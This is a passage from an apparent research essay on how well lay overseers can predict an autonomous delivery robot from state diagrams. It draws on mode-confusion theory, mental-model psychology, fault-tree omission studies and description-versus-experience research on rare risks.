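Grouping can also spoil predictions for a machine in which nothing happens by chance. Heymann and Degani analyse a simplified vehicle transmission in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. It has eight internal states: L1, L2 and L3 in low speed, M1 and M2 in medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in high. The driver pushes a lever up for a higher speed or down for a lower one. Within each speed, the transmission shifts up and down between its internal states automatically. The driver doesn't need to know the exact state, but must always know the current speed and the speed that the next push will bring.

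The obvious diagram has three boxes, "Low", "Medium" and "High". It fails because pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 leads to medium speed, while the same push from L3 leads to high speed. The "Low" box therefore has two arrows for one action, and the driver cannot tell which will apply. This uncertainty comes from the grouping, since the machine itself is entirely predictable.

Splitting "Low" in two is a natural repair, but the display can still mislead the driver. In Heymann and Degani's second design, the display starts at "Low-1", from which a push leads to medium speed. After an automatic upshift it changes to "Low-2", from which a push should lead to high. But the first upshift takes the machine only from L1 to L2. If the driver then pushes the lever, the machine goes to M1, in medium speed, while the display reads "High", so a driver who reads the display correctly is wrong about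 the machine's speed.

Heymann and Degani then give a procedure that finds a correct grouping by checking states in pairs:

1. List all 28 pairs of states, and mark a pair as incompatible if its two states belong to different speeds. This leaves seven pairs.
2. For each remaining pair, look at every event that can occur in both states. If the event leads to two states already marked as incompatible, mark the pair as incompatible too.
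3. Repeat until nothing changes, then build the largest groups in which every pair is compatible.

The first round separates L3 from L1 and L2, because pushing the lever leads to medium from L1 and L2 but to a different speed from L3. The second round separates L1 from L2, because an automatic upshift takes L1 to L2 and L2 to L3, which are already in different groups. The final grouping has five boxes: L1, L2, L3, the two medium states together, and the three high states together.

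Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, obtain the same five boxes with a variant of bisimulation. They add that to use these boxes, the driver must either keep track of the automatic shifts, perhaps by listening to the engine, or have an indicator that shows them. Likewise, a separate box for the icy kerb helps an overseer only if the overseer can find out that there is ice.

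A correct diagram may also look strange. Heymann and Degani apply their procedure to an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions, and get a diagram with five boxes and 16 transitions. Two of the nine states each belong to two boxes. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that such results are "not necessarily intuitive", and a lay reader might well prefer a neater but incorrect diagram.

### Error, restricting and augmenting states

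To check a diagram, Heymann and Degani run the machine and the user's model of it side by side, and examine every combination of machine state and box that the two can reach together. This kind of analysis can reveal three faults:

- **Error state:** the diagram puts the machine in one mode when it is in another. The push from L2 produces one, with the machine in medium speed and the display at "High".
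- **Restricting state:** the machine can make a change that the diagram leaves out. Heymann and Degani use the term "blocking state". If a diagram has no arrow from the icy kerb to a collision, its reader is in this position at the icy kerb.
- **Augmenting state:** the diagram offers a change that the machine cannot make. In an example by Combéfis and Pecheur, the user's model allows a command at the start that the machine does not yet accept.

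None of these definitions depends on frequency. One reachable error state makes a diagram incorrect, whether drivers meet it every day or once in ten years. If drivers almost never pushed the lever in L3, a diagram without a separate L3 box could have nearly perfect fidelity and still fail Heymann and Degani's check. Such checks are therefore well suited to finding rare dangerous transitions and the kinds of problems that researchers have found in autopilots.

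A diagram that predicts correctly can be large, because a rare difference of no practical importance can add a box as easily as a dangerous one. Combéfis and Pecheur modelled a domestic air conditioner with 154 states and 885 transitions, which their method reduced to 27 states and 150 transitions. Much of the remaining detail was the temperature setting, since the user has to know when the "up" and "down" buttons stop working at the ends of the range. A smaller diagram without temperatures still let the user follow the operating mode, but not predict which buttons would work. The computation also has limits, and *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) reports that its techniques could not handle a full autopilot model.

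### Diagrams with every possible arrow and diagrams from logs

One way to avoid restricting states is to draw an arrow from one box to another whenever at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second. The resulting diagram, called an over-approximation, includes everything the machine can do and usually some things it cannot. Combéfis and Pecheur call a user's model complete if it covers every sequence of events the machine can produce, even if it also contains extra ones.

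The three-box transmission diagram shows how the extra ones arise. It has an arrow from "Low" to "High" because the lever has that effect in L3. The machine starts in L1, so a driver who starts the vehicle and immediately pushes the lever cannot end up in high speed, but a reader of the diagram may conclude that this could happen. The merged kerb box causes a similar false alarm on a dry day, when its arrow to the collision shows an impossible transition. A diagram with many such arrows might teach people to ignore warnings. A computer can check each alarm and, if it is false, split the box responsible.

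Most policy diagrams instead come from recorded runs. If the records are accurate, each arrow stands for something that happened at least once, but events that did not occur during recording are missing. Such a diagram therefore under-approximates the possible arrows. For example, the log of 500 crossings has no collision arrow in 37% of cases.

However, grouping can create false routes even when every arrow is genuine. Suppose a log contains one run that starts in L1 and another in which the driver pushes the lever in L3. Merging the three low states joins parts of these two runs, so the diagram again includes the impossible route from the start straight to high speed. Diagrams based on logs can therefore both omit real dangers and include impossible routes.

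If an over-approximation has no route to a collision, the robot cannot collide, as long as the underlying model of the road and the robot is right. An arrow to a collision in this kind of diagram is a reason to investigate. In a diagram built from logs, such an arrow means the robot has collided, but the absence of a route may only mean that it has not collided yet. The two kinds of diagram can look identical, so a lay overseer needs to be told which kind they are reading.

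Over-approximation also needs more information. An engineer can draw a diagram from logs without understanding the environment, but a diagram with every possible arrow requires someone to describe everything the environment can do. If the modeller forgets about ice, the supposedly complete diagram will also leave out the icy kerb.

### From operating a machine to watching an agent

The transmission theory assumes a driver who operates the lever, whereas a lay overseer mostly watches. Combéfis and Pecheur distinguish commands, which the user triggers, from observations, which the machine triggers and the user can only notice. They say a model gives the user "full control" if, at every point in the interaction, it allows exactly the commands that the machine accepts and at least all the observations that can occur. Extra observations are acceptable because the user does not control them.

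If there are no commands, this standard requires almost nothing. Even a diagram with a single box, in which any event can follow any other, satisfies it. Combéfis and Pecheur also consider requiring that the user can always tell which mode the machine is in. If the robot's two modes are "collision" and "no collision", and the overseer can see a collision when it happens, the diagram needs only two boxes. The overseer will always know whether a collision has occurred, but will get no warning that one is likely.

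A stop button does not solve the problem. If it halts the robot equally well at a dry kerb and an icy one, the two kerbs can still share a box, because the command has the same effect at both. The theory ensures that users know what a command will do, but an overseer must also know when to use it, which depends on what the agent is about to do by itself.

The overseer therefore needs a stricter standard, under which the diagram predicts the result as soon as the robot sets off. The transmission theory does not allow for chance, because Heymann and Degani assume a machine in which the same event in the same state always has the same result. On ice, the robot crosses safely four times in five and has a collision one time in five. Further splitting cannot remove that uncertainty, because the icy kerb is already one exact state. The pair check can still be adapted to compare the sets of possible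 results. The dry kerb can lead only to the far side, while the icy kerb can also lead to a collision, so the two would get separate boxes however rare the ice was. But this version treats a risk of one in five and a risk of one in a billion alike. To distinguish them, the diagram needs correct probabilities, and therefore a lumpable grouping or something close to it.

Lumpability also works for a stochastic policy. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

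P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a), adding over all actions a,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The condition for exact prediction is the same as before. The arrows, however, now combine the agent's choices with the luck of the environment. If the robot crosses on half of its icy visits and otherwise waits safely, the arrow from the icy kerb to a collision reads 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A robot that always crosses, on ice that is half as dangerous, has the same arrow. An overseer who wants to tell the two apart needs the action probabilities in the diagram as well, and these are exact only if every state in the box has the same ones.

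For stochastic policies, Topin and Veloso suggest averaging the action probabilities over the states in a box. This can make a consistent agent look erratic. For example, a robot might always cross the road when the ground is dry and always wait when it is icy. If the dry and icy states share a box, and half of the recorded visits are icy, the label will give a 50% chance of crossing. An overseer would probably conclude that the robot hesitates at random, although anyone who knew whether the ground was icy could predict its choice every time.

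## What a reader builds in the mind from a diagram

Even an exact diagram is useful only if its readers form the right expectations from it. The depot manager will rarely be looking at the diagram when the robot reaches the kerb, so they will mostly rely on what they remember and can work out from memory. The theory of mental models describes how people do this, and it implies that readers of policy diagrams are likely to make several specific mistakes.

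### Two meanings of "mental model"

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry small-scale models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them before acting. Such a model has to work like the thing it represents but need not look like it. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, which reproduces the rise and fall of the sea with pulleys and levers. A policy diagram is also a small-scale model, drawn on paper, from which the reader has to build a mental one.

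Later researchers used the term "mental model" in two ways. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) uses it for a representation of a possibility, which people construct as they think through a question. In research on human-computer interaction, a mental model is a person's more lasting knowledge of how a machine behaves. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) traces this sense to Donald Norman and describes the user's model as a state machine that runs in the mind alongside the real one. An overseer needs both kinds of model. The manager draws on lasting knowledge of the robot to imagine what it might do this morning.

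Norman observed in 1983 that these lasting models are incomplete and unstable, that people forget details they have not used for some time, and that they confuse similar devices. People also struggle to "run" their models in their heads, and often take extra physical steps to avoid mental planning. The models are still good enough for most everyday use. This suggests that the icy kerb would be among the first boxes in a policy diagram that a manager forgets after a mild winter, much as pilots appear to forget autopilot transitions they rarely use. A manager with two types of robot might also remember one robot's caution as the other's.

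A gap in the user's mental model can stay hidden for some time. In an example by Bredereke and Lankenau, a machine has four modes, but its user knows of only three. One sequence of four inputs gives the results the user expects. In another, the machine enters the unknown mode at the second input, but the first unexpected result comes at the fourth. The delivery robot could mislead a manager in the same way. It sets off across ice just as it does across dry ground, so a manager whose mental model has no icy kerb will notice nothing unusual then. The manager will be surprised only if the robot collides, which happens on one icy crossing in five.

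### Reasoning from possibilities

Johnson-Laird's theory has three main assumptions. Each model stands for a distinct possibility, or for what several possibilities have in common. A model has, as far as possible, the same structure as what it represents. When people build models from a description, they represent what is true in each possibility and tend to leave out what is false, which saves working memory. People judge a conclusion necessary if it holds in all their models, probable if it holds in most, and possible if it holds in some.

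The second assumption supports the use of diagrams, since boxes and arrows have the same structure as the agent's behaviour. Johnson-Laird reports that diagrams of this kind improved students' reasoning. Realistic pictures may be less helpful. People reasoned most slowly about relations that are easy to visualise, such as "dirtier than", probably because the images brought in irrelevant detail. The screen images that Takagi and colleagues used instead of written labels might slow readers in a similar way, although the reasoning experiments did not use policy diagrams.

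The third assumption, the principle of truth, leads to errors that people make with great confidence. In one experiment, participants read three statements about a hand of cards and learned that only one was true:

1. There is a king or an ace, or both.
2. There is a queen or an ace, or both.
3. There is a jack or a ten, or both.

Participants were told that only one of three statements about a hand of cards was true. When asked whether the hand could contain an ace, 95% said yes. It could not, because an ace would make the first two statements both true. The participants had pictured each statement as true without also picturing the other two as false. On a set of such problems, only 15% of answers were correct, compared with 91% on similar problems where this shortcut does no harm. According to *Illusions in modal reasoning*, people do make "mental footnotes" about what is false, but judging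 by the 15% of correct answers, they seldom use them.

The careless robot's fault is the kind this principle would hide, because it is something the robot fails to do. The diagram shows that the robot crosses at the icy kerb. The important fact for safety is that it does not wait, which the diagram shows only by having no arrow for waiting. A reader could correctly answer whether the robot waits for ice to clear, but may never think of the question without being asked.

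### Which arrows readers follow

An absent arrow causes a different mistake when the missing event is a danger. Johnson-Laird describes a problem with two premises, "Anne loves Beth" and "Everyone loves anyone who loves someone". Most people see that everyone must love Anne. But most say it doesn't follow that Charles loves Diana, because neither has been mentioned and so neither is in their mental model. It does follow, because everyone loves Anne, so everyone loves someone, and by the second premise everyone loves everyone.

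When a diagram is drawn from a log without a collision, and its only arrow from the icy kerb leads to the far side, the reader builds one model, a safe crossing on ice. The reader has no model that includes a collision, so a collision seems impossible. The reader has mistaken a record of past events for a complete list of what can happen. The theory predicts this mistake, and experiments on omitted branches have tested something close to it.

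The Charles and Diana example also shows how hard it is to apply one premise twice. Readers of a diagram face a similar demand when they must follow the same arrow on every visit to see how a small risk adds up over a winter.

When a diagram has several branches, people tend to start with a typical case. Many people who hear that Al is a blood relative of Ben, and Ben of Cath, conclude that Al and Cath are blood relatives. They are thinking of a line of descent, and overlook that Al and Cath could be Ben's parents. A reader of the robot's diagram would similarly start with the arrow marked 0.99, which leads to the dry kerb and then the far side. In the family problem, a clue that people can be related by marriage helped to prevent the mistake. Writing "What if there is ice?" beside the diagram might do the same.

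Whether people look beyond the first case depends partly on whether they find the conclusion believable. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment in which participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen were wine-drinkers, which does not follow. When "Italians" replaced "wine-drinkers", very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians. The logic was identical, but the absurd conclusion made people search for a counterexample. The manager of a robot that has crossed safely all autumn will find it easy to believe that the robot gets across, and so may not look for a case in which it doesn't.

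Johnson-Laird uses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show how dangerous a single wrong model can be. The ship left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, and capsized. A crew member normally closed the doors before the ship put to sea, but on that voyage nobody had.

### How many branches fit in memory

Readers would avoid these mistakes if they considered every branch, but their memory is limited. Johnson-Laird puts the general limit at about three models, though it varies from person to person. In one study, members of the public combined two statements of the form "A or B, but not both". Together the statements left two possibilities, and just over 20% of people drew an accurate conclusion. When the statements said "or both" instead, they left five possibilities, and fewer than 5% succeeded. Among Princeton students, the success rate fell from about 75% to less than 30%.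 The most common answers fit only one of the possibilities.

A visit by the robot has three possible outcomes: a safe crossing on dry ground, a safe crossing on ice, or a collision on ice. Three possibilities already reach the limit, and two visits in a row have nine. In Gross's bridge-maintenance chain, with about eight transitions per state, a reader looking two steps ahead would face about 64 routes. A printed diagram spares the reader from remembering the arrows, but the reader must still keep track of which combinations they have considered. The theory therefore implies that people will cope better with a long diagram that seldom branches than with a short one that branches at every box.

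In another study, participants correctly rejected 74% of conclusions that were consistent with the premises but did not follow from them, and they used a counterexample in about half of these cases. So people can look for exceptions, and the practical problem is to give them a reason to do it.

### Learners who studied a diagram of a device

The best-known evidence that a diagram can give people a useful mental model comes from *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983), a technical report that became a journal article in 1984. Forty people learned to make one light flash on a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. They had ten procedures to learn, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned them by rote. The other half first studied a block diagram that presented the panel as the controls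 of a weapon on the starship *Enterprise* and showed how power flowed through a booster to two energy stores and on to the weapon. They had to answer every question in a quiz on the diagram correctly before they could continue.

The diagram group then learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over ten procedures, that saved about 760 seconds, less than the 1,141 seconds they had spent learning the diagram. The larger benefits appeared in three later tests, the last a week after training. Across these tests, the diagram group used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote group. Some procedures contained unnecessary steps, and in the final test the diagram group left these out in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with 16% for the rote group.

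A second experiment tested whether people were working out the procedures from the diagram. Ten students had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find a normal procedure that needed at least 7. Four of the five who had not studied it started with a procedure that needed only 5 actions, but took an average of 26 to find it. On the first round of malfunctions, the averages were 9.2 actions with the diagram and 23.1 without. All five students without the diagram said at some point that the device was unreliable, and one said it seemed "totally random".

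The diagram also misled people. By the proportions Kieras and Bovair report, the diagram group failed to press the first firing button about 49 times and the rote group about 15 times, because they had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. In one malfunction, the weapon itself was broken and a light showed that the main energy store was working. Trying the other store was therefore pointless, yet 80% of the diagram group and 90% of the rote group tried it. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the separate procedures into one rule, "try the other store before giving up". This fits Norman's observation that people will take extra physical steps to avoid mental ones.

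Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then tested which part of the training had helped. Thirty students received materials with or without the *Star Trek* story, and with or without details of how the controls connected to the components. Those who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions per procedure, compared with 21.0 for those who did not. The story had no significant effect, even though one group had read a long account of the weapon's imaginary physics. This is encouraging for policy diagrams, which mostly show which states lead to which others. An overseer may gain more from a small diagram with correct connections than from a lecture on neural networks.

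But these learners had an easier task than an overseer. They pressed the buttons themselves and saw the results at once, their diagram was correct, and none of its connections worked by chance. The experiments therefore support the claim that people without technical training can reason from a small, accurate diagram, but provide no evidence that people notice when a diagram omits something. Kieras and Bovair also note that a model of a device helps only when people have to work something out, which is why telephone users do not need to understand the exchange. A manager with a firm rule to keep the robot indoors in frost could likewise do without the diagram.

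### Why a diagram can feel clearer than it is

Readers may also overestimate what they have learned. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment, in which participants learned a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta.

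Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, found a similar gap in people's knowledge. Students who described everyday electronic devices from memory largely agreed on what the devices were for and how to use them, but their accounts of the insides were sketchy and inconsistent. People may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works inside, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests, partly because "How does this work?" can be a question about either. An overseer who signs a form stating "I understand how this system works" may be thinking only of how to use it.

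The illusion is easy to reproduce. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 participants. They also examined the effect of power, which matters for people whose job is to approve or stop a machine. Power made people more confident in general but had little effect on the illusion.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were using explanations of an AI system. Forty participants in supervised sessions and 107 online workers acted as private lenders. They saw a program's predictions of whether borrowers would default, with shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower contributed. They became less confident that they understood the program after the researchers tested them on it.

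According to Chromik and colleagues, people who can name the main parts of a system often assume they understand how the whole works. This suspected cause of the illusion of understanding applies to policy diagrams because short labels such as "at the kerb" and "safe on the far side" make every part easy to name, even a box that merges dry and icy visits. However, the illusion is weaker for procedures and stories than for mechanisms, and a policy diagram is more like a procedure or a story because it describes a sequence of events. Readers may therefore judge their grasp of the usual route fairly well but overrate their understanding of why the agent takes it.

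Asking overseers to write down what the agent will do in several named situations would probably make them less confident, but it might not show them where their knowledge is weak. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also makes people less confident that they understand unrelated ones. Someone would still have to mark the overseers' answers to show them what they got wrong.

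### What rival theories would predict

The main older rival to the theory of mental models is mental logic, the view that people extract the logical form of what they are told and apply formal rules to it. Many psychologists once held this view, and Johnson-Laird lists his own 1975 proposal among such theories. If it is right, a problem is harder the more steps its proof takes, so readers of a policy diagram should struggle with long routes even when there are no branches. The theory of mental models predicts that branching is the main difficulty. The two theories also make different predictions about absent arrows. No rule of logic leads from "the log contains no collision" to "a collision is impossible", so people who reason by rules should leave the question open unless they assume the diagram is complete.

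Some evidence supports the prediction about proof steps, but a test with spatial layouts went against it. People heard how five objects were arranged and had to work out where two of them were relative to each other. One version took an extra step to solve by formal rules, yet Johnson-Laird reports no reliable difference in difficulty. Problems were much harder when the description fitted two different layouts, as the theory of mental models predicts. Johnson-Laird is summarizing the evidence as an advocate of the theory, and acknowledges that critics remain unconvinced by its account of "if".

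A newer group of theories treats everyday reasoning as a matter of probability. Readers would then weigh each branch by how likely it is, and take an absent arrow as evidence of a low risk whose strength depends on the size of the log. A simple rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not occurred in n trials is

1 / (n + 2).

After five safe crossings on ice, this gives a collision risk of 1 in 7, or about 14%. After 50, it gives 1 in 52, or about 2%. A strict version of this view is hard to reconcile with a study of more than 500 of Italy's best high-school graduates. The graduates judged how probable various explanations were, for example of why a gun had not fired when someone pulled the trigger. They ranked "someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets in its chamber" as more probable than either half of that statement alone, which is mathematically impossible. People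 might still use probabilities in a rough way.

An experimenter could distinguish the three theories by showing all readers the same diagram, with no collision arrow, and telling some that it came from five icy crossings and others that it came from 50. If readers reason with probabilities, those told five should estimate a clearly higher risk of collision. If they reason by formal rules, both groups should say they cannot tell. If they build a single model, both groups should say a collision is impossible. This last prediction is the least secure, because people also use what they already know when they build models, and most adults have slipped on ice. A hazard that readers have never encountered would test it more fairly.

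## Experiments on missing branches, rare events and repeated risk

Psychologists have studied how people respond to missing branches and rare events by asking them to judge fault trees, gambles and sequences of events. These tasks differ from reading a policy diagram, so the results do not carry over directly to lay overseers, but they show how large some of the mistakes predicted by the theory of mental models can be.

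### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978, in which 148 college students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by such a failure and estimated how many were due to each cause.

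The full tree named six causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh category covered "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw this version. The other 55 saw one of two shortened trees, each missing three of the named causes. All the students read in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

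Students with a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The correct figures in this table are the sum of what people with the full tree assigned to the missing causes and to "all other problems".

| Readers | Missing causes | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
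| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing causes accounted for 39 percentage points, and only about 6 of those points moved to "other". The students gave most of the rest to causes they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The figures suggest a larger difference, since mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students whose tree lacked the same branches. This estimate is rough because only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people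 who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged the car less likely overall to fail to start. This finding matters more for oversight because a trimmed policy diagram could similarly make a whole machine look more reliable, including to someone who never considers the missing branch.

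The students' task was in one way easier than reading a policy diagram, because they had a box for everything the tree left out and a warning that something was missing. A diagram drawn from a log has neither unless an engineer adds them. An "anything else" box would be easy to add, but the students' answers suggest that it would only partly correct the reader's expectations.

The missing causes were also common, accounting for 39% to 53% of the students' imagined failures, whereas the delivery robot collides on one crossing in 500. The fault-tree results cannot show how people treat the omission of such a rare event, or an omission in a machine they have never used.

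### Why missing causes stay out of mind

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility. The ambiguity explanation is that people may disagree about where a cause belongs. For example, a corroded battery cable could go under "battery" or "all other problems". The credibility explanation is that people may trust a tree to include the important causes, which the researchers tested by varying how believable their cover story was. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity sometimes adds to it.

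Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability that description A is true rather than description B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description, or roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. Listing the particular cases that a description covers, which the theory calls unpacking, generally increases its support. "All other problems" lists nothing, so it gets too little.

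*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. On the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%, and gastroenteritis received 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

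Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked to judge. They asked one group of medical students how likely a heart patient was to survive a hospital stay and another group how likely the patient was to die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The formula predicts a total of 100%, because both questions compare the same two descriptions. If people had exaggerated both probabilities, the total should have been well over 100%.

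Unpacking also affected decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32% did. This is some of the best evidence that the contents of a list can change people's decisions as well as their estimates.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes a rival explanation, that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little. In the fault-tree experiment, so "other" would start at about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four. Across five studies, the paper found a pull towards equal probabilities that the earlier explanations could not fully account for. This pull was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis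 also showed it.

Both theories predict that the layout of a policy diagram can affect how dangerous an agent seems. If an engineer draws ten boxes for ordinary crossings and one for a collision, readers would be expected to think a collision less likely than if one box covered all the ordinary crossings, even though the robot is the same. The effect should be strongest for diagrams without probabilities, such as the animated replays that Takagi and colleagues tested. People in the experiments had to estimate the probabilities themselves, which is unnecessary when a diagram shows a figure such as 0.002 beside an arrow.

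Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For the robot, this would mean splitting "at the kerb" into "at a dry kerb", "at an icy kerb" and perhaps "at a blocked kerb". But Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Scientists who raised remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s soon regretted it, because people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Drawing every conceivable accident could therefore frighten an overseer away from a safe robot.

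### Rare outcomes on paper and in experience

People can make very different decisions about the same risk depending on whether they learn about it from a description, such as a diagram that includes the rare branch, or from experience, by watching the robot.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between simple gambles. There were six choices, and each student made three. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed an outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

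The choice most like the robot's crossing was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Over all six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The readers chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and the samplers chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. The experiment measured only choices and did not ask people to estimate the probabilities.

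Part of the explanation is that small samples tend to underrepresent rare outcomes. The samplers made a median of 15 clicks per choice, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance, each person should see that outcome twice on average, but about 392 people will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it more than twice. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

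Later outcomes also seemed to influence choices more. The outcomes in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for those in the first half. Rare events are less likely to be among the most recent outcomes, so people who rely on recent outcomes would neglect rare events even after a long series.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between readers and samplers was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, which is much smaller than in the original experiment. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared by one of the two measures. When one option was certain and the other risky, it was about 20 points. An overseer who can stop the robot often faces this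 last kind of choice, between a certain delay and a small chance of a collision.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from unrepresentative samples. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such samples explain it, while Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events more than such samples can explain. Wulff and colleagues call small samples the largest cause. When people could stop sampling whenever they liked, they drew a median of 20 times and missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

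Studies that reduced or removed the sampling error still found an average gap of 14.8 points, but results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 and depended heavily on the method. In two studies, readers received a description of exactly what another person had sampled, and the gaps were only 4.8 and 10 points. This method can make the choice trivial, because if the sampler never saw a rare prize, the reader doesn't learn of it either, and both will take the other option. Two experiments that instead made everyone's sample match the true probabilities found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 points.

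Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates. The gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. Small samples therefore explain much of the gap but not all of it, and the share they explain varies by method.

The evidence that recent events have more influence is weaker. Of 21 studies, ten found that later outcomes had more influence than earlier ones, nine found no difference, and two found the opposite. The effect depended on whether people could decide when to stop sampling.

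### A printed 0.002 and a set of clips

Suppose the depot manager watches 20 randomly chosen clips of the robot crossing. There is a 96% chance that none shows a collision, and an 82% chance that none shows ice. The manager would have to watch 347 clips to have an even chance of seeing a collision. If any of the 20 clips does show one, the observed collision rate will be at least 5%, which is 25 times the true average. So a small set of clips almost always makes the risk look too low, and otherwise makes it look far too high.

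The manager could instead read a diagram with an arrow marked 0.002. The gambling experiments suggest that this would make the manager more cautious than only watching clips would. Two colleagues, one who read the diagram and one who watched clips, could then disagree about the robot without either misreading the evidence. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about a vaccine for the same reason. The parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure, while few doctors have ever seen one.

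The prediction is less certain for a probability as low as 0.002. The rarest outcome in the 2004 experiment had a probability of 0.025, more than 12 times as high, and some readers may treat anything much smaller as zero. Participants in these experiments were also choosing on their own behalf between options with few outcomes, whereas an overseer has to follow several arrows and may be deciding about a danger to other people.

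Extra caution would not correct the merged kerb box either. A manager who treated the 0.002 probability as ten times higher would act on a risk of 2%, which is too high for a dry day and only a tenth of the real risk on an icy one. If the log contained no collision, the diagram would have no collision arrow to overweight, and the reader would lose the main advantage of a description.

Someone could choose clips that include a rare collision, but that choice would shape the manager's impression of how often collisions happen. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar problem with news reports. Students and members of a civic organisation estimated how many people die from each of 41 causes, and later research compared their estimates with coverage in two American newspapers. Even with the true death rates held constant, estimates and coverage were strongly correlated (0.89 and 0.85). The researchers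 note that public opinion may also influence newspapers, so this does not prove that coverage caused the errors. It would be sensible to caption any clip of a rare failure with the failure's true frequency.

### A small risk taken many times

A manager who correctly understands the risk of one crossing must still judge the risk over a whole winter. Everyday experience is a poor guide to this. Slovic and colleagues observe that bad drivers speed and follow too closely on trip after trip without an accident. The drivers take this as proof of their skill, and the accidents they see in the news happen to other people, so they may feel justified in not wearing a seat belt.

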